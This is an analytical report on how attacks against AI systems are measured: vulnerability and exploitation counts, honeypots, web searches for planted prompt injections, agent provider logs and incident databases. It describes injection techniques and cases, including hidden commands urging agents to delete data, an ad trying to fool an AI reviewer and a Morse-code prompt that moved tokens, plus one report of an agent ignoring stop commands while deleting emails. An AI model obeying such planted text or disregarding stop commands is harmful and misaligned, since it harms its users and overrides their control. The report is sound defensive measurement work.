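Hardware explains much of the gap between Google's and TrendAI's counts. From 2018 to 2025, 51.4% of TrendAI's AI vulnerabilities were in its category for graphics processors (GPUs) and AI hardware, which includes Nvidia's drivers. Girnus and colleagues don't give that category's total for 2025, but they forecast 1,000 to 1,300 flaws in it for 2026, a rise of 10% to 43%, which implies about 909 in 2025. Google's total for all AI-related software that year was below 576, so it can't include everything TrendAI counts as AI hardware.

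Without that category, TrendAI's 2025 count is still about 1,221, more than twice Google's. TrendAI's category for language-model tools alone had 756 flaws. The rest of the gap probably comes from how the two teams decide which flaws count as AI flaws. TrendAI searches CVE records for keywords and then has a language model check each match. This method could, for example, count a flaw in a web-shop plug-in that includes a chatbot. Google may have used a shorter list of products or stricter matching, but the totals don't show which.

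Kaspersky's figure for late 2025 is closer to Google's 2025 average of fewer than 144 flaws a quarter than to TrendAI's average of 532. Kaspersky also draws on GitHub's security advisories and a Russian government database, so some of its entries may have no CVE. One product, OpenClaw, contributes heavily to the jump, with more than 200 CVEs in the second quarter of 2026. If the 935 includes all of them and OpenClaw had almost none in late 2025, flaws in the other products rose about eightfold, compared with tenfold overall.

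The growth rates look contradictory mainly because they cover different periods. TrendAI's 34.6% rise is from 2024 to 2025. Google's monthly average at least roughly quadrupled from 2025 to 2026, from under 48 to over 187, while Kaspersky compares two quarters six months apart. Within TrendAI's data, flaws in software for agents grew much faster than the total, from 74 in 2024 to 263 in 2025, while those in GPUs and AI hardware grew by 21.6%. A broad definition that includes a large, slow-growing category lowers the overall growth rate.

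All three counts depend on how hard people look for flaws. TrendAI's count rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, largely because Google audited its own machine-learning library, TensorFlow. Girnus and colleagues call that jump artificial but regard the 2025 rise as real because it is spread over many categories. Their argument is weakened by the fact that researchers can also spread out their searches. In 2025 the hacking contest Pwn2Own opened a category for AI infrastructure, and Girnus and colleagues expect more findings to follow. Their claim that the move towards flaws in applications "indicates attackers are following AI adoption into production" goes beyond the data, because a disclosed flaw is only evidence that somebody, often a researcher, found it.

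### Exploited flaws in AI products

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck added 495 known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) to its catalog in the first half of 2026, 28 of them in AI products. VulnCheck saw attackers exploit 10 of the 28 on its decoys, which are real, vulnerable hosts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports 163 KEVs in content management systems, the software behind many websites, and 68 in network edge devices such as firewalls over the same period, both more than in AI products.

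Langflow is the best documented of them. Attackers used two Langflow flaws (CVE-2026-0769 and CVE-2026-5027) to break into VulnCheck's decoys. They then collected credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude, installed cryptocurrency miners, and tried to reach other machines. Kaspersky also found a Langflow flaw among those that advanced persistent threat groups (organised attackers that pursue chosen targets over long periods) exploited in the second quarter, and calls it one of the first cases of such a group exploiting AI technology.

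The LiteLLM gateway had a flaw (CVE-2026-42271) that let attackers run commands, take over the host and steal its credentials for other services. Such a gateway may hold a company's keys for several model providers and receive every prompt its staff send. The attackers used ordinary software flaws in both products, but AI made the targets more valuable because of their stored credentials and computing power.

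Help Net Security names the LiteLLM flaw and two Langflow flaws among the "handful" that Google confirmed as exploited. Google's handful and VulnCheck's 28 can both be right, because VulnCheck catalogues far more exploited flaws of every kind. It added about 82 KEVs a month in the first half of 2026, while Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in eight months, or about 18 a month. AI products made up 5.7% of VulnCheck's KEVs, and the same share of Google's 141 would be about eight.

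VulnCheck's larger total comes partly from older flaws. Of its 495 KEVs, 148 had CVEs that were more than a year old when the first evidence of exploitation appeared. It also accepts evidence from many sources, 79 of which were the first to report at least one KEV in that half-year. Google combines its own investigations with public reporting. In a separate review of zero-days (flaws that attackers use before a patch exists), Google Threat Intelligence Group cautions that its data cover the exploitation it tracks, which may not be all of it.

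The count also depends on which products an analyst treats as AI and which catalogue they use. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 18 exploited AI products, including n8n, which may or may not run an AI agent on a given server, and Budibase, which is used to build internal business applications. An analyst with a stricter definition of AI would start from fewer than 28. An analyst who used only CISA's catalogue would miss both of the Langflow flaws that VulnCheck saw on its decoys, because CISA had listed neither by the time of the report.

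For the trend, the only earlier figure is an annual one. In 2025, VulnCheck put 14 of its 884 KEVs in the AI category.

| VulnCheck KEVs | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All products | 884 | 495 |
| AI products | 14 | 28 |
| AI products, per month | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| AI share of all KEVs | 1.6% | 5.7% |

The monthly number of newly exploited flaws in AI products quadrupled. Because the counts are small, the true increase could be anywhere from about twofold to nearly eightfold (a 95% interval that treats each known exploited vulnerability, or KEV, as an independent event). The 2025 data has no half-year breakdown, so the rise may have begun before January.

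Better detection may account for some of the increase. In October 2025, VulnCheck began adding evidence from its decoys to the catalogue. In the first half of 2026, the decoys recorded attacks on 10 of the AI KEVs (36%) but only 11% of the others, so the AI count may depend more on decoys than the rest of the catalogue does. Even if nobody else would have noticed any of those 10 flaws, the AI count without decoys would be 18, or 3 a month, which is about two and a half times the 2025 rate.

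### Why recent flaws look safer than they are

Evidence of exploitation often arrives months after a flaw becomes public, so a count made today misses many recent flaws that will turn out to be exploited. Statisticians call this right-censoring because the missing events lie beyond the right end of the timeline.

For the KEVs that VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026, the median time from publication of the CVE to evidence of exploitation was 80 days. About 39% had such evidence within 31 days and 70% within a year. If the flaws published in that half-year appeared at an even pace and follow the same delays, they would be three months old on average by 30 June, and VulnCheck would have listed a little under half of those it will eventually list. It would add the rest over the following years, even if attackers' interest in AI software or other targets did not change.

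Even that estimate may be too optimistic. The 80 days is a median over all flaws that entered the catalogue in one half-year, whatever their age, not over a group of flaws followed from publication. When the number of new CVEs rises quickly, recent flaws make up more of the pool from which KEVs come, so the median drops even if attackers work at the same speed.

The median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, mainly because the catalogue took in proportionally fewer old flaws. KEVs more than a year old fell from 36% of the total in 2025 to 30% in the first half of 2026. Garrity takes the lower median as a sign that flaws are reaching KEV status faster, but the detailed figures are more mixed. The share of KEVs with evidence within 31 days barely changed, from 38% to 39%, and the share with evidence on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%.

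Old flaws also complicate the KEV-to-CVE ratio, which divides the KEVs added in a period by the CVEs published in the same period. The ratio for 2025 was about 1.8% (884 KEVs and roughly 48,000 CVEs), but only 47.7% of those KEVs had 2025 identifiers. VulnCheck (2026) reports that attackers were known to have exploited only about 1% of 2025's CVEs by the end of the year. Cisco Talos' *Patch, track, repeat* found a similar pattern in CISA's catalogue, where 39% of the 2025 additions had identifiers from 2024 or earlier. The ratio roughly compares the rates at which KEVs are added and CVEs are published, but it is easy to mistake for the chance that a given flaw will be exploited.

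### Comparing groups of flaws at equal age

To compare an old group of flaws with a recent one, an analyst has to give both the same amount of time. The procedure is to choose an age, such as 31 days, and ignore everything that happened to any flaw after that age:

equal-age rate = CVEs with evidence of exploitation within 31 days of publication ÷ all CVEs published at least 31 days before the data end

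The denominator includes only flaws that have been public for the full observation window. If the data end on 30 June, a flaw published on 20 June has had only ten days, so it has to be left out if the window is longer than that, even if attackers have already used it. Otherwise the group would include recent flaws that were exploited quickly but leave out those that had not yet been exploited.

The top line uses Garrity's count. About 200 CVEs from the first half of 2026 reached KEV status within 31 days, compared with 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024. He labels the earlier figures only by year, but they almost certainly cover half-years, since more than 330 KEVs in 2025 had evidence of exploitation within 31 days. He doesn't give the number of CVEs in each group, but it can be estimated from his ratio of 1.4%, his growth rate of 45% and TrendAI's total of 48,164 CVEs for 2025.

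| All software | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVEs published (estimated) | about 23,800 | about 35,400 |
| KEVs added | 432 | 495 |
| KEV-to-CVE ratio | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| CVEs in KEV within 31 days | 194 | about 200 |
| Equal-age rate | 0.8% | 0.6% |

The equal-age rate fell by about 30%, slightly more than the ordinary ratio did. Right-censoring can't explain this decline, because both groups had 31 days of follow-up (assuming VulnCheck waited until the end of July to finish the count). Flaws from 2026 could still catch up at later ages, which an analyst can check by comparing the two groups again at 90 days, 180 days and a year.

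The same method would work for AI products, and it matters more for them because so many of their flaws are new. But with 28 KEVs spread over several age bands, a single flaw could visibly change the result, and a longer window, such as 180 days, would be safer than 31 days.

### Flaws that AI finds

Other figures cover flaws that AI tools discovered in software of any kind. Garrity combined his list of CVEs credited to Anthropic with a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative and arrived at 1,061 vulnerabilities. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. VulnCheck's count of KEVs in AI products for 2025 is also 14, but this is a coincidence.

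Most of the 14 have nothing to do with attacks on AI systems. They include flaws in Microsoft Windows, the Linux kernel and BeyondTrust's remote-access software. An AI agent called Hacktron found the BeyondTrust flaw, and Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven. That flaw belongs in a study of how AI changes the search for flaws. However, the categories overlap, since OpenClaw is on both VulnCheck's list of products with exploited AI-found flaws and its list of exploited AI products. The simplest remedy is to record, for each CVE, whether the product is an AI system and whether an AI tool found the flaw.

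Garrity concludes that AI-found flaws are no more likely to be exploited than others, because 1.3% is close to the general ratio of 1.4%. But the two figures measure different things. The 1.3% is the share of a fixed group of flaws that were exploited, while the 1.4% is the number of flaws newly exploited in a period divided by the number newly disclosed. A better comparison would be the 1% of 2025's CVEs that were exploited by the end of that year, if the AI-found flaws had been public for a similar length of time. With only 14 exploited cases, the true share for AI-found flaws could also plausibly be anywhere between 0.7% and 2.2%. The data therefore neither show nor rule out that AI-found flaws are more likely to be exploited.

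AI discovery still affects the count of flaws in AI products, because the same tools search AI software too. There may also be a large backlog. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with Claude, but Garrity could trace only 126 published CVEs to it, one of which attackers had exploited. If the rest were to become CVEs in a single quarter, the catalogue would grow by a third of a normal year or more, although the software would be no worse than before. (Some findings may be duplicates or not worth an identifier.)

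### Two readings of the falling ratio

VulnCheck's KEV-to-CVE ratio for all software peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023 and fell to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. In that half-year, new KEVs rose 10% from the previous six months, while new CVEs rose 45%. Perhaps attackers can't keep up with the number of new flaws. Or perhaps more of the new flaws are of no use to attackers, and evidence of attacks on the useful ones has yet to appear.

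The number of flaws exploited in the first month after publication has stayed steady at about 200. This could mean that attackers are at the limit of their capacity, or that none of the additional CVEs are useful to them. To tell which, we need to know something about the quality of the flaws.

Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google recorded 127 exploited flaws in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, and that disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. The monthly rate of exploited flaws increased by two thirds, much more than VulnCheck's 10%. All of this growth was in flaws that Google rates as High Risk, where the number exploited rose from 28 to 75. The number of other exploited flaws was 99 in 2025 and 66 in 2026, which is 8.25 a month in both periods.

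Attackers probably haven't run out of capacity, because they used more flaws than before, and the additional ones were the most useful. Only about 3% of the flaws disclosed in 2026 had a rating above Medium. Adding thousands of flaws from the other 97% lowers the ratio of exploited to disclosed flaws even if attackers do exactly what they did last year. However, Google's analysts may raise a flaw's rating after they see attackers use it, in which case part of the pattern would be circular.

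Kaspersky's figures suggest that the additional flaws in AI software are less serious on average. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, critical flaws rose almost fivefold, to 119, while the total rose tenfold, so the critical share fell from roughly a quarter to 13%. However, Google rated only 39% of AI-found flaws as Low Risk, compared with 69% of the rest, so the growth from AI discovery isn't limited to trivial bugs. Google attributes the difference largely to researchers directing their agents at important systems.

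The growing number of flaws less useful to attackers seems the better explanation for most of the fall, and late evidence probably adds to it. A stricter test would calculate the equal-age rate for high-risk flaws alone. That rate should stay about level if low-value flaws are diluting the total, but it should also fall if attackers are short of capacity.

It is also doubtful that the ratio has fallen for AI products. Dividing VulnCheck's count of AI KEVs by Google's count of AI flaws gives at least 2.4% for 2025 (14 out of fewer than 576) and about 2.5% for the first half of 2026 (28 out of roughly 1,100, if Google's 2026 flaws appeared at an even pace). With TrendAI's broader count, the 2025 figure would be 0.7%, so the level means little. The comparison over time is somewhat better because it uses the same two sources for both periods, and it suggests that exploited flaws in AI products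 have grown about as fast as disclosed ones. A proper series would apply one fixed list of AI products to both the CVEs and the KEVs and show new products separately, as in the host counts.

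## Detecting attacks with honeypots, web searches and service logs

Some attacks on AI systems don't require a software flaw. An attacker can run models at the owner's expense on an Ollama server that has no login, use a stolen access key to a commercial model, or plant instructions for AI agents in a web page. These attacks may not lead to a CVE or KEV entry, so researchers count them by setting up decoys, searching archived web pages and reading the logs of services that people use.

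### How an AI honeypot works

An AI honeypot imitates a system that attackers want, such as a model server or a gateway that holds keys for several providers. It has a public address and answers on the same port and in the same format as the real product, so that scanners identify it as the real product. Simple honeypots send canned replies, while fuller ones run the real software on an isolated machine, which lets an intruder go further while the operator records each step. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes a fleet that mixed model servers, gateways and agents across several cloud providers and regions.

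A honeypot contains no sensitive data, and Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* describes every interaction with it as a potential signal. It has no ordinary users, so the operator doesn't have to separate attacks from normal traffic. But many visitors are not attackers. They include researchers looking for flaws to report and search services such as Censys, which send requests to honeypots as they do to everything else.

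A honeypot counts attempts on a decoy. Even a complete takeover of the decoy does its owner almost no harm, and a thousand attempts don't show that anyone lost a real server. A useful log also separates visitors who only check whether a model is there from those who use it and those who take control of the machine. Otherwise, a visitor who sends a one-word greeting counts as much as one who installs a cryptocurrency miner.

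### Sessions per decoy per day

Most vendors report sessions, meaning groups of requests that they attribute to one visit. The total depends on how many decoys they run and for how long, so the figure to publish is a rate:

sessions per decoy per day = sessions ÷ (number of decoys × days online)

The table uses invented numbers to illustrate why. In the middle column, the operator adds 30 decoys of the same type as the existing ones. In the right-hand column, the 30 new decoys imitate gateways, which attract more visitors.

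| | January | June, more Ollama decoys | June, gateway decoys added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama decoys | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Gateway decoys | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Daily sessions per Ollama decoy | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Daily sessions per gateway decoy | – | – | 60 |
| Sessions in 30 days | 6,000 | 24,000 | 60,000 |
| Sessions per decoy per day | 20 | 20 | 50 |

Adding Ollama decoys quadruples the total even though each decoy receives the same traffic as before, and dividing by decoy-days removes this false rise. But adding gateways raises the rate itself, from 20 to 50 per decoy-day, because it changes the mix of decoys. Publishing a separate rate for each type and following a fixed group of decoys over time corrects for this. A decoy's traffic may also change as it ages, once search services have listed it or attackers have recognised it.

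A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes reports from people who monitor attacks on the internet, examined two weeks of requests to a single server that ran no AI services. Roughly 200 of the requests, or about 14 per day, were attempts to find AI systems or their credentials. Attempts to open an MCP connection came from 49 addresses, more than any other category. The scanners evidently try servers at random, so an exposed AI system will probably receive some of these requests even if nobody has singled it out.

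### Three campaigns of 2025 and 2026

GreyNoise, a company that records internet scans, captured 91,403 "attack sessions" on its Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. Two IP addresses produced 80,469 of them, or 88%, in eleven days from 28 December. They sent harmless test questions to more than 73 model endpoints, apparently to find misconfigured gateways that would give free access to commercial models. The decoys received the most common message, "hi", 32,716 times. GreyNoise attributes this campaign to a professional attacker building a list of targets, because both addresses had a history of exploiting other flaws.

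The same total includes a second campaign, in which visitors tried to make the decoys send requests to outside servers. GreyNoise thinks the visitors were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* (2026) reports similar activity on its own decoys over three weeks in spring, which confirms that the technique is in use but does not establish who used it.

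Without the two busy addresses, GreyNoise's decoys recorded 10,934 sessions, roughly 100 a day. During the eleven days, the two addresses added about 7,300 a day. A chart of sessions would therefore show a large surge, while a chart of source addresses would rise by only two. Vendors should publish both counts, along with the share of sessions that comes from the busiest sources. GreyNoise doesn't give the number of decoys, so readers can't calculate a rate per decoy.

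In the same winter, Pillar Security's decoys recorded a campaign that went beyond building lists. Techzine reports 35,000 sessions against exposed model and MCP endpoints between December 2025 and January 2026, averaging 972 a day, which implies a period of about 36 days. Pillar describes a supply chain of linked groups that found open endpoints, checked that they worked and sold access to them. The daily average covers all of Pillar's decoys, so the rate per decoy depends on how many there were. It would be about 97 sessions a day with 10 decoys and fewer than 10 with 100. Adding Pillar's sessions to GreyNoise's would make the figures even harder to interpret, because the periods overlap and the same scanners may have visited both companies' decoys.

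*Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes what intruders did after getting into decoys of LiteLLM, Langflow, Ollama and other AI services, but gives no session counts. On the LiteLLM decoys, attackers read the gateway's master key directly from the running program's memory, where a general-purpose password stealer would not have looked. They also asked the gateway which model was behind it, which would help them decide whether access was worth stealing. Other attackers installed cryptocurrency miners, as also happened on VulnCheck's decoys. This is good evidence that some attackers have adapted their tools to AI software, but it can't show whether their number is growing.

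A decoy can record the theft of a key but usually not what happens to the key afterwards. One way to find out is to plant keys that open only a monitored account, so that any later use shows that someone took the key and tried it.

### A rise that several sensors recorded

HoneyLabs' *What scanners are actually trying against AI infrastructure* (2026) counts the different addresses that contacted Ollama's default port on its sensors each week. The count rose from 5 in the week of 22 February to 72 the week after. GreyNoise's *At The Edge Clear* (2026) reports a 374% rise in searches for Ollama models for 2 to 9 March, and the SANS Internet Storm Center dates the first reports of searches for OpenClaw's files to 10 March. The jump at HoneyLabs alone could easily be the result of a change in its sensors, but the similar timing across the three sources suggests that scanners added AI software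 to their lists at about that time.

The rise then stopped, and from the week of 1 March to the week of 10 May HoneyLabs counted between 44 and 85 addresses a week. The count fell to 35 in the week of 17 May and 27 the week after. HoneyLabs attributes the dip at least partly to data ending in the middle of a week, but this can explain only the last figure, since the week of 17 May was complete. Anyone who had projected GreyNoise's weekly percentage forward would have forecast very rapid growth, which the longer series doesn't show.

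In May, HoneyLabs also recorded 3,861 requests probing for gateways to Anthropic's models, from three addresses at one hosting company. One of GreyNoise's two busy addresses was on the same company's network. The same operator may be behind both sets of traffic, or different operators may rent from the same provider, which is another reason not to add up sessions from different vendors.

### Searching the web for planted instructions

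Honeypots wait for attackers to visit, so they miss an attacker who writes instructions into a web page for an AI agent to read. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) is the largest search for it that reports how much was searched. It used about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which provided 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts.

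They first searched for 3,963 typical phrases, mostly variations on telling a model to ignore its instructions, and found 27,860 matches. Many were in tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted the matches in groups and examined the doubtful ones individually. They confirmed 12,075, or 43%, on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. (They accepted all 5,408 matches in HTTP headers, the technical lines that a server sends before a page, on the reasoning that nobody writes a tutorial there.)

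pages: 9,676 ÷ 1.2 billion ≈ 8 per million

hosts: 285 ÷ 24.8 million ≈ 11 per million

Both figures are minimums because the search mostly missed instructions in other languages or in disguised wording, and it couldn't find text behind logins or text that a site shows only to AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues also report a larger total of 15,387 injections, but 3,312 of these came from targeted searches of Censys and Shodan, so dividing the total by 1.2 billion would overstate prevalence.

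Hosts are the better unit for counting text that site owners plant, because an owner can put one instruction into a header that appears on thousands of pages. On a job board or marketplace, thousands of people can each plant their own text on one host, so it is better to count pages.

### How many of them are malicious

The malicious share depends almost entirely on how "malicious" is defined. In the combined set of 15,387, Khodayari and colleagues classify 8,894 (58%) as attempts to disrupt AI systems, which they count as offensive. Nearly all of these tell the model to produce nonsense, and many look like a site owner's revenge on companies that copy web content. The set contains 157 attempts to make a system run a harmful command and 13 attempts to extract data, together about 1% of the total.

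Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a more alarming mix. Irrelevant output was again the largest category, at 28.6%, but attempts to destroy data made up 14.2%. The data come from the company's own monitoring, which may cover more hostile sites than a general archive does. Unit 42 doesn't report how many pages it examined, so these shares of its detections can't be converted into a rate for the web. The share of attempts to get past AI content moderators is also inconsistent, at 9.5% in the text and 5.5% in the chart.

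Google searched several editions of Common Crawl, each with 2 to 3 billion pages. It matched phrases, had its model Gemini judge the intent, and then checked the results by hand. Most of the results were pranks, search-engine promotion, advice to AI readers or attempts to keep them away. Google found few attempts to steal data and little sophistication. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate, it would double about every seven and a half months.

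Google doesn't publish enough information to support that growth rate. It doesn't give the number of malicious pages, and a rise from 25 to 33, for example, could easily be due to chance. It also doesn't say whether the 32% refers to pages found or to pages found per million searched. Editions of the archive vary in size by up to half, so if the 32% refers to pages found and the February edition was a third larger than the November one, the entire increase could come from searching more pages.

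Measuring how long planted instructions last requires repeated searches. Khodayari and colleagues checked older copies of their October pages and found that 93% of those with a copy from three months earlier already contained planted instructions, as did 66% of those with a copy from a year earlier. This makes the instructions seem long-lived, but the method leaves out every page whose owner removed them before October. When the team loaded pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements had gone. That check didn't cover injections in headers, which may last longer. Because a count of planted pages in an archive includes old text, counting new attacks requires recording when each text first appears.

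### From planted text to a successful injection

*You Get What You Sample* (2026) distinguishes two objectives in web security research, measuring prevalence (how widespread a problem is) and measuring impact (its real-world consequences). Searches of the web measure prevalence. A planted instruction has consequences only if an agent visits the page, its software passes the text to the model, the model obeys, and the agent has a tool that can carry out the instruction. Nearly half of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed in Common Crawl were in HTTP headers, so an agent whose software discards headers would never read them.

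They tested the obedience step with 100 of the injections they had found, asking 13 models to summarise the pages in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Another 654 runs ended in errors, mostly because the page was too long for the model, so those runs don't show that the model resisted the injection. The models had no tools to misuse, and nobody knows how often real agents visit these pages, so multiplying 12,075 by 1.6% would not give the number of victims.

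Unit 42 rates an attack's severity by the attacker's intent, because defenders have little information about which techniques succeed. A hidden comment with instructions for an AI agent to delete its database therefore counts as critical even if no agent has ever read it. Unit 42's best-known case is a scam advertisement containing 24 separate attempts to get an AI reviewer to approve it. The intent to deceive is clear, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed ad checker.

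Wiz has stronger evidence that attacks succeeded, but only against honeypots. Attackers tried to make agents contact an outside server, which would confirm that a command had run, and successful sessions ended with a cryptocurrency miner on the machine. Wiz didn't capture the prompts, so it inferred prompt injection from the programs that ran and from published attack methods. An ordinary flaw that lets strangers run commands could leave similar traces, so these cases count as compromised honeypots and, more tentatively, as prompt injections.

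### What a provider's logs add

A provider can use its logs to see which planted instructions its agents encountered. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined pages that a browser agent from Perplexity, an AI search company, read between September 2025 and September 2026. The agent's own classifier flagged about 603,000 pages. The team added a sample of pages with suspicious phrases and removed duplicates, which left 1,092,957 pages. Three models then judged each page twice, and the team kept the 58,036 pages (5.3%) that were judged to contain an injection in at least four of the six votes.

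The 5.3% is a share of suspicious pages. The share of all pages with an injection is unknown because the team doesn't report how many pages the agent read. The figures also show that raw alerts can be badly misleading. Even if the classifier had flagged every confirmed page, the three models would have confirmed only about one in ten of its flags.

Chen and colleagues also report the number of distinct injections per quarter, counting each text once, in the quarter it first appeared. The first and last periods are incomplete, so daily averages are easier to compare.

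| Period | Different injections | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1,573 | 52 |
| October to December 2025 | 13,500 | 147 |
| January to March 2026 | 4,281 | 48 |
| April to June 2026 | 7,437 | 82 |
| 1 July to 21 September 2026 | 3,761 | 45 |

Perplexity's series fell by two thirds between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, while Google's malicious category rose by 32% between November and February. Both can be right, because Google searched an archive of mostly static pages, whereas Perplexity's log depends on which sites its users visit and how many users it has. Counting each text only once also lowers later figures if attackers keep reusing old wording. The autumn peak could reflect more attacks, more browsing, or changes in the classifier or the sample, and only the number of pages read each month would help tell these explanations apart.

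New combinations of attack type, placement and goal appeared more slowly in the third quarter of 2026, at 5 per thousand injections compared with about 10 in each of the first two quarters. The team argues that attacks are diversifying because the total number of combinations rose from 481 at the end of 2025 to 614, but that total is cumulative, so it can't fall.

### What a company's own logs add

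A company can record instructions planted in its email, shared documents and internal messages, which public searches can't reach, and see what its agents did next. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, used such records to check whether activity seen on decoys had also reached real systems. It searched all its customers' data for the addresses, test questions and callback domains that GreyNoise had published, and reports no matches. This is reassuring about those customers' agents, but it is little evidence about unprotected Ollama servers whose owners have never bought a security product.

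Some company statistics that look like attack counts measure risky use of AI instead. The security company Check Point found that between 87% and 93% of organisations had at least one "high-risk AI interaction" each month from October 2025 to May 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it’s doing the break-in*. Such an interaction can be an employee pasting confidential data into a chatbot, with no attacker involved. The measure also has little room to rise, because an organisation with one risky prompt counts as much as one with ten thousand.

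Even a count of real attacks can rise while harm falls. Suppose that 1,000 planted instructions reach a company's agents in a year. Its filter blocks and logs 800, and the agents follow 10 of the other 200. The next year another 1,000 arrive, but a better filter blocks and logs 900, and the agents follow 5 of the other 100. Logged attacks have risen from 800 to 900, while successful attacks have fallen from 10 to 5. If staff notice two of the first year's ten successful attacks and the company discloses one, the public record for that year contains one attack.

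A company's service log includes blocked attempts, which make it large compared with the harm done, and misses successful attacks that went undetected. Most of the log is confidential, so it doesn't appear in public sources. The company should report blocked attempts, attempts that reached a model and confirmed harmful actions as separate series. It can estimate how many attacks it fails to detect by planting harmless test instructions and checking how many its filter recognises, though attackers may use wording that the tests don't cover.

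Detecting the use of stolen keys requires another log, the model provider's, because the thief's requests go there. The provider can look for a sudden change in a key's request volume or location, while the key's owner may notice only the bill. Outsiders could calculate a rate of misuse only if the provider published the numbers of misused and active keys.

The denominators in the last column below are worth recording from the first day, because they are often impossible to reconstruct later.

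| Sensor | What it detects | What it misses | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Scans, attempts to use open servers, theft of planted keys | Losses on real systems, attacks aimed at particular victims | Decoy-days for each type of decoy |
| Log of an ordinary server | Background searches for AI services and credential files | What an intruder would do after finding one | Server-days |
| Web search | Planted instructions on public pages | Private messages and documents, text shown only to agents, whether any agent obeyed | Pages and hosts searched |
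| Agent provider's log | Planted instructions that its agents read | Injections its filter fails to recognise, other providers' users | Pages or messages read by agents |
| Company's own log | Injections in mail and documents, harmful actions by agents | Unrecognised attacks, tools that staff use without approval | Outside texts read, or agent-days |
| Model provider's usage log | Sudden changes in the use of a stolen key | Misuse that resembles the owner's use, open servers that need no key | Active keys per month |

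## What incident databases and case studies can and cannot show

Companies don't disclose most of the attacks they log. The few that become public usually appear in news stories, court filings or security companies' blog posts, and several organisations collect these accounts in databases. Most entries in these databases don't involve an attack on an AI system, so the totals are not a count of such attacks.

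### Four databases and their entry rules

The AI Incident Database lists events in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Contributors submit reports, mostly news articles, and human editors decide whether each one describes a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, so its coverage depends heavily on what a small group of people happens to read.

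The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the automated *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The monitor takes groups of articles about the same event from a news service, and language models sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm but hasn't yet.

Two other collections focus on weaknesses in AI systems. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, which catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems and illustrates them with case studies. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a community project, records failures of models and AI products, including biased or inaccurate output.

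| Database | Source | Entry rule | Unit | Duplicates | Share concerned with security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submitted reports, mostly news | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | Incident | Editors merge reports | Small |
| OECD monitor | Automated news search | Actual or plausible harm involving AI | Group of news articles | Many remain | Small |
| ATLAS case studies | Published research and attack reports | Shows a technique for attacking AI | Attack or exercise | Few, because editors write each study | All, but not all are real attacks |
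| AVID | Researchers' reports and other databases | Failure of a model or AI product | Flaw or report of a flaw | One flaw can have several reports | Part, alongside ethics and performance |

The databases differ greatly in size. ATLAS has only a few dozen case studies. In mid-November 2026, the newest entry in the AI Incident Database was number 1828, so it holds roughly that many incidents if editors have withdrawn or merged few entries. The OECD monitor had about 18,935 entries. When Mengesha and colleagues counted them in spring, 37% were hazards.

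The OECD monitor's larger total doesn't mean it records ten times as many attacks. None of its ten entries for 10 November 2026 is an attack on an AI system. They include job cuts at the airline Qantas, Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts, and a forecast of job losses in Germany. An entry from the day before is closer to an attack. It describes how an outside security firm exploited a flaw in third-party software and exposed account data of Korean companies that use Claude.

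For the AI Incident Database, the share can be estimated from a recent batch. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorts the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 by theme. The largest group, with 27, is scams and impersonation, while 11 are in a group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Judging by their titles, at least three of the 11 are attacks on AI systems:

- Someone hid instructions in a Brazilian court petition to manipulate a system called Galileu.
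- Attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support bot.
- A user sent a prompt in Morse code that made a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens.

In at least three others, attackers used AI as a tool, and at least three more had no attacker (in one, an OpenClaw agent tried to delete a user's emails despite commands to stop). That leaves three to five attacks on AI systems, or 2% to 3% of the batch, if the other groups contain none.

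Atherton warns against reading the groups as measures of how often harms occur. After seeing reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election, he searched the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo, which is more than the whole group that includes cybersecurity. A similar search for old prompt injection cases could double or triple the number of recorded attacks even if no new attacks had occurred.

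Small changes in reporting can combine to produce a large change in the number of recorded incidents. Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between an event and a database entry. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, keep a record and pass it to someone who reports it. The report then has to reach the database, and the event has to fit the database's scope. If half of the remaining cases pass each step, 1.6% end up in the database (0.5⁶). If 60% pass, 4.7% do (0.6⁶), so the count roughly triples while the number of attacks stays the same.

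### The AI Index series

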